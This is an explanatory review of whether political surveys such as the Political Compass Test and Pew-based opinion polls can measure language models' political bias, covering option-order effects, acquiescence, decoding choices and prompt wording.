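# Can surveys measure the political bias of language models?

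## How is a language model given a political survey, and what was concluded from it?

A large language model is a program that continues text. Given a prompt, it computes a probability for every possible next piece of text (a token), picks one, and repeats. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on these models. Because millions of people use them to look things up, summarise news and draft arguments, researchers want to know whether their output favours one political side. Since about the start of 2023, researchers have usually tested this by giving a model a political quiz or opinion poll designed for people, recording which options it picks, and treating the result as the model's political position. Most of these studies have placed the models on the left. Whether the surveys can support that conclusion is a question about measurement, and it does not depend on which political positions are right.

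Researchers give political surveys to language models in two main ways. Some use a test with a scoring key, which turns the model's answers into a position on a scale. Others use opinion polls, which have no key, and compare the model's answers with those of groups of people.

### A test with a scoring key

The most popular test is the Political Compass Test (PCT), an online questionnaire from 2001. Its makers, who run the website The Political Compass, thought that a single left-right scale mixed economic views with social ones. Their example is France's National Front, which people call far right although its economic policies have sometimes been to the left of the French Socialists'. So the test has two axes, an economic one from left to right and a social one from libertarian to authoritarian.

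The respondent reads 62 one-sentence propositions, such as "The freer the market, the freer the people". Seven are about the country and the world, 14 about the economy, 18 about personal social values, 12 about wider society, five about religion and six about sex. Each has four answer options, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", with no neutral option.

To give this test to a model, the researcher writes a prompt for each proposition. *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) describes a prompt that opens with a question ("What is your opinion on the following proposition"), then gives the proposition and the four options. Most researchers add a forced-choice prompt, an instruction to pick one of the options, because the key can only score a valid answer, meaning a response that picks exactly one option. A paragraph weighing both sides can't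 be scored. A short program then searches each reply for an option's label, and the scoring rule converts the 62 choices into two coordinates between −10 and +10, with left and libertarian on the negative side. A few researchers instead let the model write an open-ended answer and have a second model classify it as agreement or disagreement.

The exact scoring rule is proprietary, but outsiders have recovered it. Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, submitted 372 random answer sheets to the site and fitted a linear model to the coordinates that came back. On 50 sheets held out of the fitting, their predictions missed by about 0.003 points, so for practical purposes the rule is known. It is a weighted sum on each axis:

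coordinate = constant + the sum, over all propositions, of the points attached to the chosen option

Eighteen propositions count toward the economic axis and 43 toward the social axis. One, about monopolies and "predator multinationals", counts toward neither. *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* (Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues, 2025) used an earlier reconstruction with 17 economic and 45 social items. Switching from one extreme option to the other on an economic item moves the economic coordinate by 1.11 points on average, while the same switch on a social item moves the social coordinate by 0.47. Switching three economic answers this way can therefore shift a model by more than three points. Debevc and colleagues calculate that random answers would produce a variance of 3.91 on the economic axis and 1.54 on the social axis, so chance alone would typically scatter economic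 scores by about two points.

The direction of the propositions also affects the score. For example, agreeing that "Good parents sometimes have to spank their children" moves the respondent towards the authoritarian end, which *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (Törnberg and Schimmel, 2026) counts as right. The paper codes all 62 propositions this way and finds 36 on which agreement is the right-wing answer, 20 on which it is the left-wing answer, and six with no clear political content. A respondent who ticks "agree" every time without reading, a habit survey researchers call acquiescence, would score (36 − 20)/62, or about +0.26, on a simple scale that counts every item equally. This places the respondent right of centre without their having any political view. Nearly all of the imbalance comes from the social items, where agreement is right-wing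 on 25 and left-wing on 10. The economic items split 11 to 10, so the shift is towards authority and hardly at all towards the free market.

Debevc and colleagues also find the social items lopsided, 31 to 12, but they report that a respondent who always strongly disagrees scores +4.36 on the social axis, which is on the authoritarian side. On Törnberg and Schimmel's coding, that respondent should land on the libertarian side. Many of the propositions praise discipline, obedience or punishment, which fits Törnberg and Schimmel's coding better, but nobody has explained the discrepancy.

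Törnberg and Schimmel argue that the imbalance strengthens the finding of a left lean, since models score left on a test where a habit of agreeing would move their scores right. This argument holds for a model that tends to agree, but a habit of disagreeing would move a model's score left. Gurgurov and colleagues found that all seven of their models chose the two "disagree" options slightly more often than the two "agree" options. This does not settle whether the models have a habit of disagreeing or left-wing views, because a respondent with sincere left-wing views would also disagree more often than agree on a test with so many right-coded propositions.

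### Answer probabilities set against opinion polls

*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) introduced a dataset called OpinionQA. It contains 1,498 multiple-choice questions from 15 polls by Pew Research, a US polling organisation, along with the answers of the thousands of Americans who took part.

The prompt contains a question followed by its lettered options, in the order that the pollsters chose. The researchers read off the probability that the model assigns to each letter as the next token, rather than having it write an answer. They set aside the option to refuse and rescale the remaining probabilities to add up to one. They treat the result as the model's distribution of opinion on that question. For people, the corresponding distribution is the share of respondents who chose each option, with the usual survey weights. Santurkar and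 colleagues computed it for the whole panel and for each of 60 demographic groups.

It remains to say how close two distributions are. Survey options usually have an order, so a measure that only checked whether the same option came out on top would throw information away. Santurkar and colleagues number the options 1 to N and use the Wasserstein distance, the smallest amount of probability that one would have to move, multiplied by the number of steps it has to travel, to turn one distribution into the other. Their alignment score is:

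alignment = the average, over all questions, of 1 − distance/(N − 1)

Suppose everybody in a group picks "a great deal", the first of four options. A model that puts all its probability on that option scores 1. A model that puts it all on the second option, "a fair amount", is one step away and scores 1 − 1/3, or 0.67. A model that puts it all on the last option, "not at all", is three steps away and scores 0.

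One advantage over the PCT is that this method compares models with actual people. The PCT's origin is only the point where its designers' weights cancel out, and Debevc and colleagues note that there is no reason to think any country's public falls at that point.

The nine models came from OpenAI and AI21 Labs. Some were base models, trained only to continue text from the internet, and others were trained further on human feedback, which means people's judgements of their answers. The base models' answers were closest to those of moderates and people on lower incomes. The answers of OpenAI's feedback-trained models were closest to those of people who were liberal, well educated and well off. AI21's feedback-trained model showed no such shift, so the shift was specific to OpenAI's training and may not be a general effect of training on human feedback.

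OpenAI's text-davinci-003, the most recent of its models in the study, had an alignment score of 0.721 with liberals and 0.683 with conservatives. The scores for davinci, a related base model, were 0.774 and 0.773. The later model was therefore further from both groups, especially conservatives. This is partly because it typically put more than 99% of its probability on a single option, whereas real liberals disagree with one another. Its answers leaned left on average, but on religion they were closer to those of conservatives.

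### What the early studies concluded

David Rozado published early PCT results for ChatGPT in a blog post in December 2022 and in a paper, *The Political Biases of ChatGPT*, two months later. The results placed the chatbot at about (−5, −5), well inside the left-libertarian quarter. *Is GPT-4 Less Politically Biased than GPT-3.5?* (2024) reports that Rozado used 15 political tests in this work, including the PCT, and that all but one placed the chatbot on the left. In January 2023 Jochen Hartmann, Jasper Schwenzow and Maximilian Witte reported a position of about (−7, −5) in *The Political Ideology of Conversational AI*. According to Gurgurov and colleagues, Hartmann's team also used statements from voting advice applications, websites that match voters with parties, and found an overlap of more than 72% with the Green parties of Germany and the Netherlands.

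Shangbin Feng and colleagues compared 14 models in July 2023 and got more varied results, with older models of the BERT family more conservative and OpenAI's GPT models more liberal. In August, Fabio Motoki, Valdemar Pinho Neto and Victor Rodrigues had ChatGPT answer as itself, as an average Democrat and as an average Republican, and concluded that it had a systematic left bias. Rozado then extended his testing to 24 models and 11 tests in *The Political Preferences of LLMs* (2024), again with mostly left-leaning results. Together with Santurkar and colleagues' poll comparison, these studies made it look as if several teams had independently found a left lean.

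Röttger and colleagues searched the literature up to 12 February 2024 and found 12 works that had given the Political Compass Test (PCT) to a language model. All 12 tested some version of GPT-3.5, the OpenAI model behind the early ChatGPT, and only five tested any other model. Ten used a forced-choice prompt. Only three tested robustness in any way beyond repeating the same prompt. Eight did not report their generation settings, such as the temperature, which controls how random the choice of each token is. Six of those eight had very likely sampled only one answer per question.

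According to the review's own listing, two of the 12, a student thesis and a think-tank report by Rozado, reused the PCT results from Rozado's 2023 paper, so the 12 contain at most ten separate measurements. In the 2024 study, Rozado put each question to a model up to ten times until it gave a valid answer, and filled in a random answer if it never did. The three robustness checks had mixed results. Hartmann and colleagues found ChatGPT noticeably closer to the centre when they negated the propositions. Motoki and colleagues saw substantial variation when they shuffled the propositions. Feng and colleagues found that stability under rewording differed between models, with GPT-3.5 the most stable.

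On the English test, placements of GPT-3.5's various versions range from about −7 to 0 on the economic axis and from −6 to −4 on the social axis. Feng and colleagues, who let the model write freely, got the economic score of 0, which makes GPT-3.5 libertarian but not left-wing. Another team translated the test into Bangla and got 2 on the economic axis and 3 on the social axis, which is right-wing and authoritarian. So the libertarian half of the early finding was fairly consistent in English, but the economic half depended a good deal on who gave the test and how.

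### From a score to a claim about the model

In survey research, a measure is reliable if it gives about the same result when someone repeats it under conditions that shouldn't matter, and valid if it captures what its users take it to capture. A measure can be reliable without being valid. For example, a test that put every respondent at (−5, −5) would be perfectly reliable but worthless.

The PCT's validity is doubtful even for people. Faulborn, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *Only a Little to the Left*, point out that its makers have published little about how they developed the propositions or whom they tested them on, that some propositions are loaded, and that others ("Astrology accurately explains many things") have no obvious bearing on politics. They prefer questions from the World Values Survey, which social scientists have used for decades. That survey is a better instrument, but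 its track record comes from human respondents and does not automatically apply to language models.

Some researchers defend the PCT because different tests give similar results. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) uses it for that reason, citing Rozado's results across many tests. The agreement is some evidence for the PCT, but Rozado gave the models all those tests in much the same way, as multiple-choice questions with an instruction to choose. If that procedure distorts the answers, it can distort them on every test.

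Concluding that a model leans left because it scored −5 requires several assumptions. One is that its answers depend on the content of the propositions rather than, for example, the order or lettering of the options. Another is that the answers stay the same when the questions are reworded, a form of reliability that researchers call paraphrase robustness. Faulborn and colleagues connect this to political scientists' definition of ideology as a coherent and stable set of ideas. A model that agrees with both a statement and its opposite cannot be placed on the scale.

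The answers must also not depend on who is asking. Pollsters have long known that people adjust their answers to the interviewer. The default prompt in these studies is the survey question alone, with no information about the person asking, and it is neutral only if the model does not assume who that person is.

Finally, the score has to predict what the model does when people use it. This is called ecological validity, or how closely the test setting matches the use one draws conclusions about. It matters more than usual here because people test models out of concern about how they behave in use. People seldom ask a chatbot to reply with a single letter. In 2023, Santurkar and colleagues acknowledged that it was an open question whether the liberal lean they had measured in multiple-choice answers would appear in a conversation.

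## Do the answers follow the content of the question or its format?

A respondent who chooses by what the options mean should give the same answer whatever order the options come in. Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) tested this in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* by giving 43 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, the same survey questions with the options in many different orders. Much of the apparent difference between models came from the order and lettering of the options.

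### Shuffling the options

The researchers took 25 factual multiple-choice questions from the 2019 American Community Survey, which the US Census Bureau runs every year, on matters such as sex, education, health insurance and income. About 3.2 million people's answers are available for comparison. Some questions divide people much more evenly than others. Americans split almost equally between male and female, but nearly all answer "no" when asked whether they have given birth in the past 12 months. As in Santurkar and colleagues' study, the researchers used the probability the model gave to each option's letter.

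They measured how evenly a model spreads its answers with normalized entropy. For a question with k options, where p is the probability of each option:

normalized entropy = −(the sum, over all options, of p × log p) / log k

Entropy is 0 if the model always picks the same option and 1 if it picks all of them equally often. A model that responded to content should have high entropy on the question about sex and low entropy on the one about births. The base models scored about the same on both. Their entropy depended mostly on their size, with larger models giving more even answers to nearly every question.

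To find out why, the researchers put the options in every possible order while keeping the letters alphabetical. (They capped this at 5,000 orders for questions with more than six options, and at 50 for OpenAI's models because of the cost.) Each option takes its turn at "A", so a model that goes only by content should pick "A" one time in k on average. Any departure from this is its A-bias:

A-bias = P("A") − 1/k

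All the models had a substantial A-bias. It was strongest in models with a few billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) or fewer. Models trained on instructions or human feedback had about as strong a bias as base models.

Since "A" always came first, this could have been a preference for the first position. In a further experiment on open base models, the researchers shuffled letters and positions separately and found that the letter usually mattered more. They suspected this was because many English sentences begin with the word "A". When they replaced the label "B" with "I", another common first word, small models favoured "I". Labels such as R, S and N weakened the preference for particular letters but strengthened the preference for particular positions, so more neutral labels don't solve the problem.

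More recent studies of small models also find large format effects, though not always in the same direction. In *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026), reversing the answer scale moved the average response of Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model, by about 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the model favoured options near the end of the list. In *The Unsampled Truth* (2026), Schwager, Hau and colleagues gave personality questionnaires to 13 open models with up to 14 billion parameters. In most of these models, changing the option symbols (for example, from 1–5 to A–E) or the task instruction shifted the answers more than paraphrasing the question did.

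Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues removed these effects by averaging a model's answers over all the orders of the options. They called this average the model's adjusted response. Suppose a model picks "A" 80% of the time whatever "A" stands for. It appears to agree 80% of the time when "agree" is A and "disagree" is B, and 20% of the time when the two are swapped. Its A-bias is 0.3 and its adjusted response is 50% agreement, which is right for a model that ignores the content. But averaging doesn't remove a real preference. A model that agreed 90% of the time with "agree" listed first and 40% of the time with it listed second would have an adjusted agreement of 65%.

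After this adjustment, base models of every size had a normalized entropy close to 1 on every question, which means they answered almost uniformly at random. The differences between them in the raw data had come mostly from the format.

### Why an even answer resembles some groups more than others

The researchers then compared the adjusted responses with the census answers, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If p is the model's probability for an option and q is the share of people who chose it:

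KL = the sum, over all options, of p × ln(p/q)

It is 0 when the two distributions match and grows as they move apart. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat.

The model in the example above has an adjusted response of 50/50. Its divergence from a group that splits 60/40 is 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.6) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.4), or about 0.02 nats, and its divergence from a group that splits 90/10 is about 0.51 nats. The model therefore looks far closer to the 60/40 group, although its answer did not depend on the question's content. Its divergence from a group that splits 10/90 is the same as from the 90/10 group, so the measure does not show which side the model is on. Santurkar and colleagues' alignment score has the same problem, since it would be 0.9 for the 60/40 group and 0.6 for both the 90/10 and 10/90 groups.

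This is why alignment scores can track how evenly a group's answers are divided. In the census data, every model appeared most similar to the subgroups whose answers were most evenly divided. The pattern largely held when the researchers repeated the analysis on the Pew polls that Santurkar and colleagues had used, and on about 2,300 questions from international surveys covering 60 countries.

It also offers a simpler explanation for some of Santurkar and colleagues' results, one that doesn't depend on whose writing was in the training data. Base models best matched moderates, people on lower incomes, Protestants and Catholics, and these are the political, income and religious groups whose answers on those polls are nearest to uniform. Santurkar and colleagues also found that models represented widowed people and people over 65 poorly, and these are the marital-status and age groups whose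 answers are furthest from uniform.

The explanation has less support for the finding that matters most here, the shift of OpenAI's feedback-trained models towards liberals. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues suggest that this too could be an artefact of ordering and labelling, but they left OpenAI's models out of their analysis of the opinion polls because of the cost, so they did not test this.

Evenly spread answers alone are also unlikely to explain why text-davinci-003 was closer to one political group than the other. The base model davinci was about equally close to liberals and conservatives. If its answers were close to uniform, as large base models' answers tend to be, the two groups must be about equally divided on these polls. In that case, the gap in text-davinci-003 must come from the content of the options or from a preference for certain letters or positions, and only shuffling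 the options could show which.

### How far the critique reaches

One weakness of the census study is that its questions have no sensible answer for a model. If the prompt asks for "this person's sex" without describing a person, an even split is reasonable. That doesn't show that the same model would split its answers evenly on taxes or abortion.

The analysis of opinion polls partly addresses this objection, because the answers of all the open models tested were closer to uniform than to those of any demographic group. But a model can be close to uniform and still lean consistently to one side. For example, a model that splits 60/40 towards the left on every question is closer to 50/50 than to a party whose supporters split 90/10.

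Models trained to follow instructions, which are the kind people use, varied much more in adjusted entropy from question to question, so they were responding to content to some extent. This did not generally bring their answers closer to the census, except among the largest models. GPT-4 came closest, but its answers were nearer to the census than to the uniform baseline on only 6 of the 25 questions. GPT-4 and Llama 3, the newest models in the study, are now more than two years old.

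Letter probabilities also may not match what a model writes. A chatbot might begin its reply with "Sure" or decline to answer, and the probability of "A" as its first token is then a poor guide to the reply. In *My Answer is C*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) compared the most probable letter with the written answer on 414 of the Pew questions, using six instruction-trained models and ten orderings of the answer options. They trained a classifier to identify the option chosen in each written reply. The most probable letter differed from the written answer 66.2% of the time for the smallest Llama 2 chat model and 13.3% of the time for the largest.

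Refusals caused many of the mismatches. The smallest model declined to answer about half the questions. The prompt could also skew which letter was most probable. When it included a sample question with the answer "C", the largest Llama 2 model's most probable letter was "C" about 85% of the time, while its written answers were spread more evenly.

Written answers were more consistent than letter probabilities across the ten orders in five of the six models, although a model that keeps refusing will also look consistent. *Look at the Text* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) found a similar advantage on exam questions. In the two models whose letters and written answers disagreed more than half the time, the written answers depended less on option order than the letter probabilities did, even after a statistical correction for letter preferences. Order still affected the written answers more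 than typing errors or swapped words did. The problem therefore remains for research that scores written replies, as most PCT studies do, but the census study's figures may overstate it.

Debevc and colleagues applied a similar adjustment to the PCT, using eight models from the Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 families with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They reversed the order of the options, the order of the labels, or both, and averaged the results. They also varied the language and the instructions. They then measured the share of propositions for which a model's most probable answer was in the libertarian-left direction. A model that followed only the format would score 50%.

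The smallest model, Gemma 3 1B, scored exactly that. The share rose with size in both families, reaching 71% on the economic axis and 70% on the social axis for the largest Gemma model, and 67% and 69% for the largest Qwen model. So the larger models respond to the propositions, and their lean persists after the shuffling, though about three in ten of their answers point the other way. Gemma 3 1B also shows that a model can score near the centre of the compass because it ignores the propositions, rather than because its views are moderate.

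These results make it hard to attribute the early left-wing scores to a habit of picking the first option. On the PCT that option is "strongly disagree", and Debevc and colleagues calculate that a model that always chose it would get an economic score of about zero.

### Habits of agreeing and disagreeing

Shuffling the options cannot remove acquiescence. A model that picks "agree" wherever it appears will have no bias toward option A, but its answers still won't depend on the proposition.

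It isn't clear whether language models favor positive or negative answers. Törnberg and Schimmel report a tendency to agree, while Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, reports a tendency to say "no", whether or not "no" means disagreement. Braun gave five models classification tasks on legal texts, such as judging whether a contract clause is valid, and worded the tasks in several ways. These included a neutral choice ("valid" or "void"), a yes/no question, and requests to agree or disagree that the clause was valid. In English, every model chose the negative answer 31% to 203% more often on the yes/no version than on the neutral one. The results in German and Polish showed no clear pattern.

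Braun's own counts fit a habit of disagreeing better than a habit of saying "no". GPT-4o rejected the suggested answer 1,265 times out of 3,394 on the neutral English questions and 2,145 times on the yes/no version. When the prompt asked whether it disagreed, so that rejecting the answer required a "yes", it rejected the answer 1,918 times. A preference for the word "no" should have pushed that number below 1,265. The other four models also rejected the suggested answer more often in this version than in the neutral one. These were legal classifications, not political opinions, but a habit of disagreeing would move a PCT score to the left on Törnberg and Schimmel's coding.

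A questionnaire can be designed so that neither habit matters. Faulborn and colleagues measure a model's agreement with left-wing statements and with right-wing statements separately, then take half the difference:

bias = (agreement with the right − agreement with the left) / 2

A model that agrees with everything or disagrees with everything gets the same value for both sides and a total of zero.

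How much this matters depends on how strong the habits are. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, estimated this for 56 instruction-trained models on 29 instruments, meaning scales or tasks that each measure one trait. They relied on pairs of opposites. An anxious person will agree with "I worry about things" and disagree with "I keep my cool", whereas a respondent with a habit of agreeing will accept both. Across many respondents, real differences in anxiety therefore produce a negative correlation, ρ, between agreement with the two kinds of statement, and differences in habit produce a positive one. Under their statistical model:

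share of variance due to response bias = (1 + ρ)/2

On the five scales of a standard personality test, the correlations for people ran from −0.82 to −0.69, so response bias accounted for 9–16% of the variance. For the models, they ran from +0.61 to +0.81, so response bias accounted for 81–90%. Five of the 56 models answered every statement with the same number. Across the instruments that allowed the comparison, the bias averaged 0.23 in proprietary models and 0.48 in open models, against 0.09 for the average person. Acquiescence alone cannot explain the bias, because some models leaned towards the high end of the scale and others towards the low end.

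The 81–90% range describes differences between models on the personality scales, so it isn't the share of the measured left lean that is an artefact. Of the 29 instruments, five measure personality, 24 measure attitudes to risk, and none measures political views. The percentages also leave out what the models have in common. If every model had the same left-wing views, those views would contribute nothing to the variance between models, and response bias could account for nearly all of that variance even if the bias was small.

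A warning about one-sided questionnaires does carry over to political tests. When all or nearly all of a questionnaire's items pointed the same way, the models' answers looked highly consistent, but when the items were balanced, the consistency fell to about zero. Consistent answers are therefore poor evidence of a real trait unless the items are balanced.

On the PCT, the imbalance lies almost entirely in the social items. A simple habit of agreeing or disagreeing can therefore distort the libertarian scores more than the economic ones, even though the libertarian scores were the more consistent part of the early findings. Debevc and colleagues corrected for this by scoring the social items on which agreement is libertarian separately from those on which it is authoritarian, then averaging the two results. Such a habit therefore does not explain the 70% for the largest Gemma model.

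### One answer or many

Even with the questions and options fixed, a researcher has to decide how to get an answer from the model's probabilities. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable next token, so it gives one answer per question. Sampling draws tokens at random according to their probabilities, and the researcher can repeat it and average the results. Suppose a model would answer 8 on a ten-point scale 60% of the time and 3 otherwise. Greedy decoding gives 8, while the average of many samples is about 6.

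*On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (Libovický, 2026) compared sampling with greedy decoding, using 143 questions from the World Values Survey and four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. It defined distance as the mean squared difference between a model's answers and a country's average answers, with every scale converted to run from 0 to 1. When a Mistral model wrote out its reasoning before answering, its distance from the US public was 0.022 with sampling and 0.188 with greedy decoding. The distance between the American and British publics is 0.009, and between the German and Iranian publics 0.069. So the same model looks either like a Western country or further from Americans than Germans are from Iranians, depending on the decoding method. Greedy decoding gave the larger distance for all four models, with or without written reasoning, though sometimes only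 slightly.

The choice of measure also matters. Mean squared difference and KL divergence were only moderately correlated (0.465) across Libovický's tests. Both treat each question separately, but people's opinions on different questions tend to be related. For instance, people who want religion to play a stronger role in society may also be more likely to think that mothers of young children should stay at home. Libovický therefore also compared the correlations between answers. On this measure, pairs of countries differed by 0.64 to 0.95, but the Mistral setup that had come close to the American averages differed from Americans by 1.62, with its answers much more strongly correlated with each other than people's are.

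Decoding seems to matter less for the large commercial models. Törnberg and Schimmel asked six of them 500 Pew questions, running each question four times with sampling, and a model usually gave the same letter in all four runs. Relying on a single run is therefore less of a concern than it was for the small models. But this stability doesn't show that the answers follow the content, because a model that always picked "A" would be just as stable.

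## What changes when the model is not forced to choose, or is asked in other words?

Repeating a prompt word for word shows only whether a model answers it consistently. In four experiments, Röttger and colleagues kept the PCT's 62 propositions but changed how they asked about them. They tested up to ten models in January 2024: two versions each of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, three sizes of Llama 2, two versions of Mistral 7B, and Zephyr, which is built on Mistral. They set the temperature to zero, so a model always gave the same answer to the same prompt.

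### With and without a forced-choice prompt

In the first experiment, the prompt listed the four options but did not tell the model to pick one. Zephyr and three of the four GPT models gave no valid answers, and the fourth, a version of GPT-3.5, gave one. A version of Mistral gave the most valid answers, covering 75.8% of the propositions. So without a forced-choice prompt, the early studies could hardly have scored the GPT models.

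The researchers then read 100 of the invalid answers. The model stressed that it could not express an opinion in 95 of them. It argued both sides in 63, argued one side in 22, and refused to answer in only six.

Röttger and colleagues argue that if a model doesn't take sides by default, we learn little about it from the side it picks when forced. Some earlier researchers had seen forcing a choice as a way to reveal a model's hidden bias. The 22 one-sided answers complicate both views. They show that a model can decline to tick a box and still argue for one side, so an invalid answer isn't proof of neutrality. But the researchers found these answers by reading what the models wrote, without forcing a choice.

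The second experiment compared four forced-choice prompts. The mildest only told the model to answer with the label. The next added that the model had to pick one of the four options, the third added "or I will lose my job", and the last added that the user's grandmother would die. The GPT-4 models gave almost no valid answers to any of them, while the GPT-3.5 models gave at least 80.6%. Llama 2 gave valid answers to the two milder prompts but mostly stopped when the prompt included threats. One version of Mistral gave 100% valid answers on all four prompts.

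These figures show that the choice of prompt partly determines which models a researcher can score. They are rates of valid answers, so they don't show whether more forceful prompts push a model left or right. Other researchers have looked for ways to avoid refusals. *POW* (2025), for example, put the PCT's propositions to 27 models indirectly, partly because this method leads to fewer refusals.

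### Ten wordings of the same question

For the third experiment, Röttger and colleagues wrote ten versions of the opening question, such as "What is your view on the following proposition" and "How do you perceive the following proposition", and kept the rest of the prompt the same. They tested GPT-3.5 and Mistral, the two models that had given the most valid answers.

GPT-3.5 scored (−1.5, −1.9) when asked how it "perceives" the propositions and (−3.2, −4.4) when told to "state" its opinion. When asked for its "thoughts", it agreed that sex outside marriage is usually immoral, but it disagreed when asked for its "view". Across the ten wordings, GPT-3.5 gave contradictory answers on 23 of the 62 propositions and Mistral on 14. These counts include propositions where only one of the ten wordings produced a different answer.

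The paper describes GPT-3.5's shift as 117.1% more left-leaning and 126.3% more libertarian. These percentages compare the shift with the model's starting distance from zero. GPT-3.5 started 1.5 points left of zero and moved another 1.7, so its economic score more than doubled, although 1.7 points is less than a tenth of an axis running from −10 to 10. Had it started at −0.1, the same shift would have come out as 1,700%. Since zero has no special meaning on the PCT, the distance in points is more informative:

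distance = √(1.7² + 2.5²) ≈ 3.0

Mistral moved almost as far, 2.9 points, from (−3.6, −5.2) to (−6.0, −3.5). But the paper reports its leftward shift as only 65.6%, because the shift is a percentage of the starting score and Mistral started further from zero.

Three points is still a lot, more than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the PCT website's chart for the 2020 election. But ten sets of random answers would typically span about six points on the economic axis alone, and both models stayed in the left-libertarian quadrant under all ten wordings.

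The temperature setting may have made the models look less stable than they are. At temperature zero, a model that only slightly prefers "agree" will always answer "agree", and a small change of wording can switch its answer to "disagree". Debevc and colleagues found that lowering the temperature made the answers of larger Gemma and Qwen models less random but more sensitive to the prompt, so the total variation stayed about the same.

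In *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test* (2025), Kamal, Prakash and colleagues put the same ten wordings to four newer models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. The wording significantly affected economic scores, but not every model's social scores. According to *Understanding the Impact of Linguistic Realization Choices on LLM Stance* (2026), Haller and colleagues found in 2024 that paraphrasing some of the PCT statements themselves caused large swings in the answers and even turned agreement into disagreement.

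Kamal and colleagues also trained their models further on eight datasets, half of them political and half not. The scores often shifted significantly, whether or not the text was political. This is a problem for the test's validity, since training on text without political content shouldn't change a model's political views.

### Answers in free text

In the fourth experiment, Röttger and colleagues removed the answer options and asked GPT-3.5 and Mistral to write or say something about each proposition, for example in a blog post, a newspaper commentary or a podcast interview. GPT-4 then classified each text as agreeing, disagreeing or neither. In a sample of 200 texts, GPT-4's labels matched the researchers' almost perfectly.

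GPT-3.5 agreed with 19 propositions under most of the multiple-choice prompts but disagreed with them under most of the free-text prompts. Mistral did the same on 23. Neither model changed from disagreement to agreement on any proposition. The free-text answers were somewhat more stable across prompts, with contradictions on 13 propositions for GPT-3.5 and 10 for Mistral.

In this experiment, the researchers removed the answer options but still forced a choice, because the prompts told the model to take a "clear stance" by agreeing or disagreeing. They also tested only two models.

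All 42 changes were from agreement to disagreement, which is also suspicious. If free text brought out the models' real opinions, we would expect at least a few changes in the other direction. The pattern suggests acquiescence in the multiple-choice answers, a habit of disagreeing in the free text, or both. In the hand-labelled sample, 79% of the texts disagreed with the proposition, which is more than left-wing views alone would produce. Under Törnberg and Schimmel's coding of the PCT, a respondent who always gave the left-wing answer would disagree with only 36 of the 56 political propositions, or 64%.

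Röttger and colleagues report that both models gave more right-leaning economic answers and more libertarian social answers in free text. But when every change is from agreement to disagreement, its direction depends on which political position the proposition expresses. Agreement is the authoritarian answer on about 72% of the social items, so if a model switched to disagreement on randomly chosen ones, about 72% of the switches would be libertarian. Agreement is the left-wing answer on half of the economic items, so about half of such switches would move the model right. The table compares these expectations with the numbers of changes that fit the paper's percentages.

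| Model | Axis | Changes | Observed direction | Expected if random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Economic | 6 | 4 to the right | 3 |
| GPT-3.5 | Social | 13 | 11 libertarian | 9.4 |
| Mistral | Economic | 10 | 7 to the right | 5 |
| Mistral | Social | 13 | 9 libertarian | 9.4 |

The surplus of authoritarian statements could explain all of Mistral's libertarian shift and most of GPT-3.5's. If answers switched at random, a result at least as lopsided as GPT-3.5's would occur about one time in five.

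This calculation may overstate the effect, because a model can switch to disagreement only on propositions it agreed with before. A left-libertarian model would have agreed with relatively many left-wing and libertarian statements. Random switches would push it to the right on the economy, as happened here, but they would push it in the libertarian direction less than 72% of the time. Some of the libertarian shift may therefore be real.

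Wright, Arora and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Tropes*, dropped the demand for a clear stance. They collected 156,240 answers to the PCT from six open models, using 420 prompts that combined 20 instructions with 21 descriptions of a person, each giving one trait, such as age, nationality or political orientation. Half the instructions asked for one of the four options and an explanation, and the other half for free text. Llama 3 again agreed more often when it had to choose an option and disagreed more often in free text, where it also gave more neutral answers and refusals. So the shift towards disagreement in free text occurs even when the model isn't required to take a stance there.

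Wright and colleagues measured the gap between the two formats as:

distance = half the sum, over "agree", "disagree" and "neither", of the absolute difference between the two formats' shares

The gap was smallest when the prompt told the model to answer as a left-wing person. Wright and colleagues take this as evidence that the models lean left by default, but a habit of disagreeing in free text could also explain it. A left-wing person would disagree with most PCT propositions anyway, so the habit would change fewer answers than it would for a right-wing person, who would agree with most of them.

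They also found 584 recurring arguments in the free text. Many appeared regardless of the political orientation specified in the prompt, including that marijuana is less harmful than other legal substances. So a model's position on the compass can change a great deal while some of its arguments stay the same.

Röttger and colleagues recommend testing models in the ways people are likely to use them and always checking that results are robust. They also advise making "local" claims about the setting tested, rather than "global" claims about a model's values. They think the models fall somewhere between having a stable persona and being able to play many characters. A model took the same side on some propositions however they asked, but on others its answer was more like a draw from a range of opinions.

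### Is the direction steadier than the position?

The claim that models lean left depends only on the direction staying the same, not on exact coordinates, and there is better evidence for a consistent direction.

Ceron, Falk and colleagues, in *Beyond Prompt Brittleness* (2024), took 239 policy statements from voting advice applications in seven European countries. For each statement, they produced three paraphrases, a negated version and a version with the opposite meaning. They also used six different instructions, swapped the order of the answer labels and sampled 30 answers to each prompt. They counted a model's stance on a statement as reliable only if it passed every test. For instance, a model that agreed with a statement supporting a tax had to disagree with the negated version.

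Six students answered a sample of the same statements for comparison. The researchers measured consistency with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance, and negative when answers tend to be opposite. On paraphrases, the students scored 0.90, the largest Llama 2 model 0.89, and the other five models between 0.52 and 0.66. Negating a statement should reverse the answer and give a score near −1. The students scored −0.69, but no model scored below −0.36. Even the largest model often gave the same answer to a statement and its negation.

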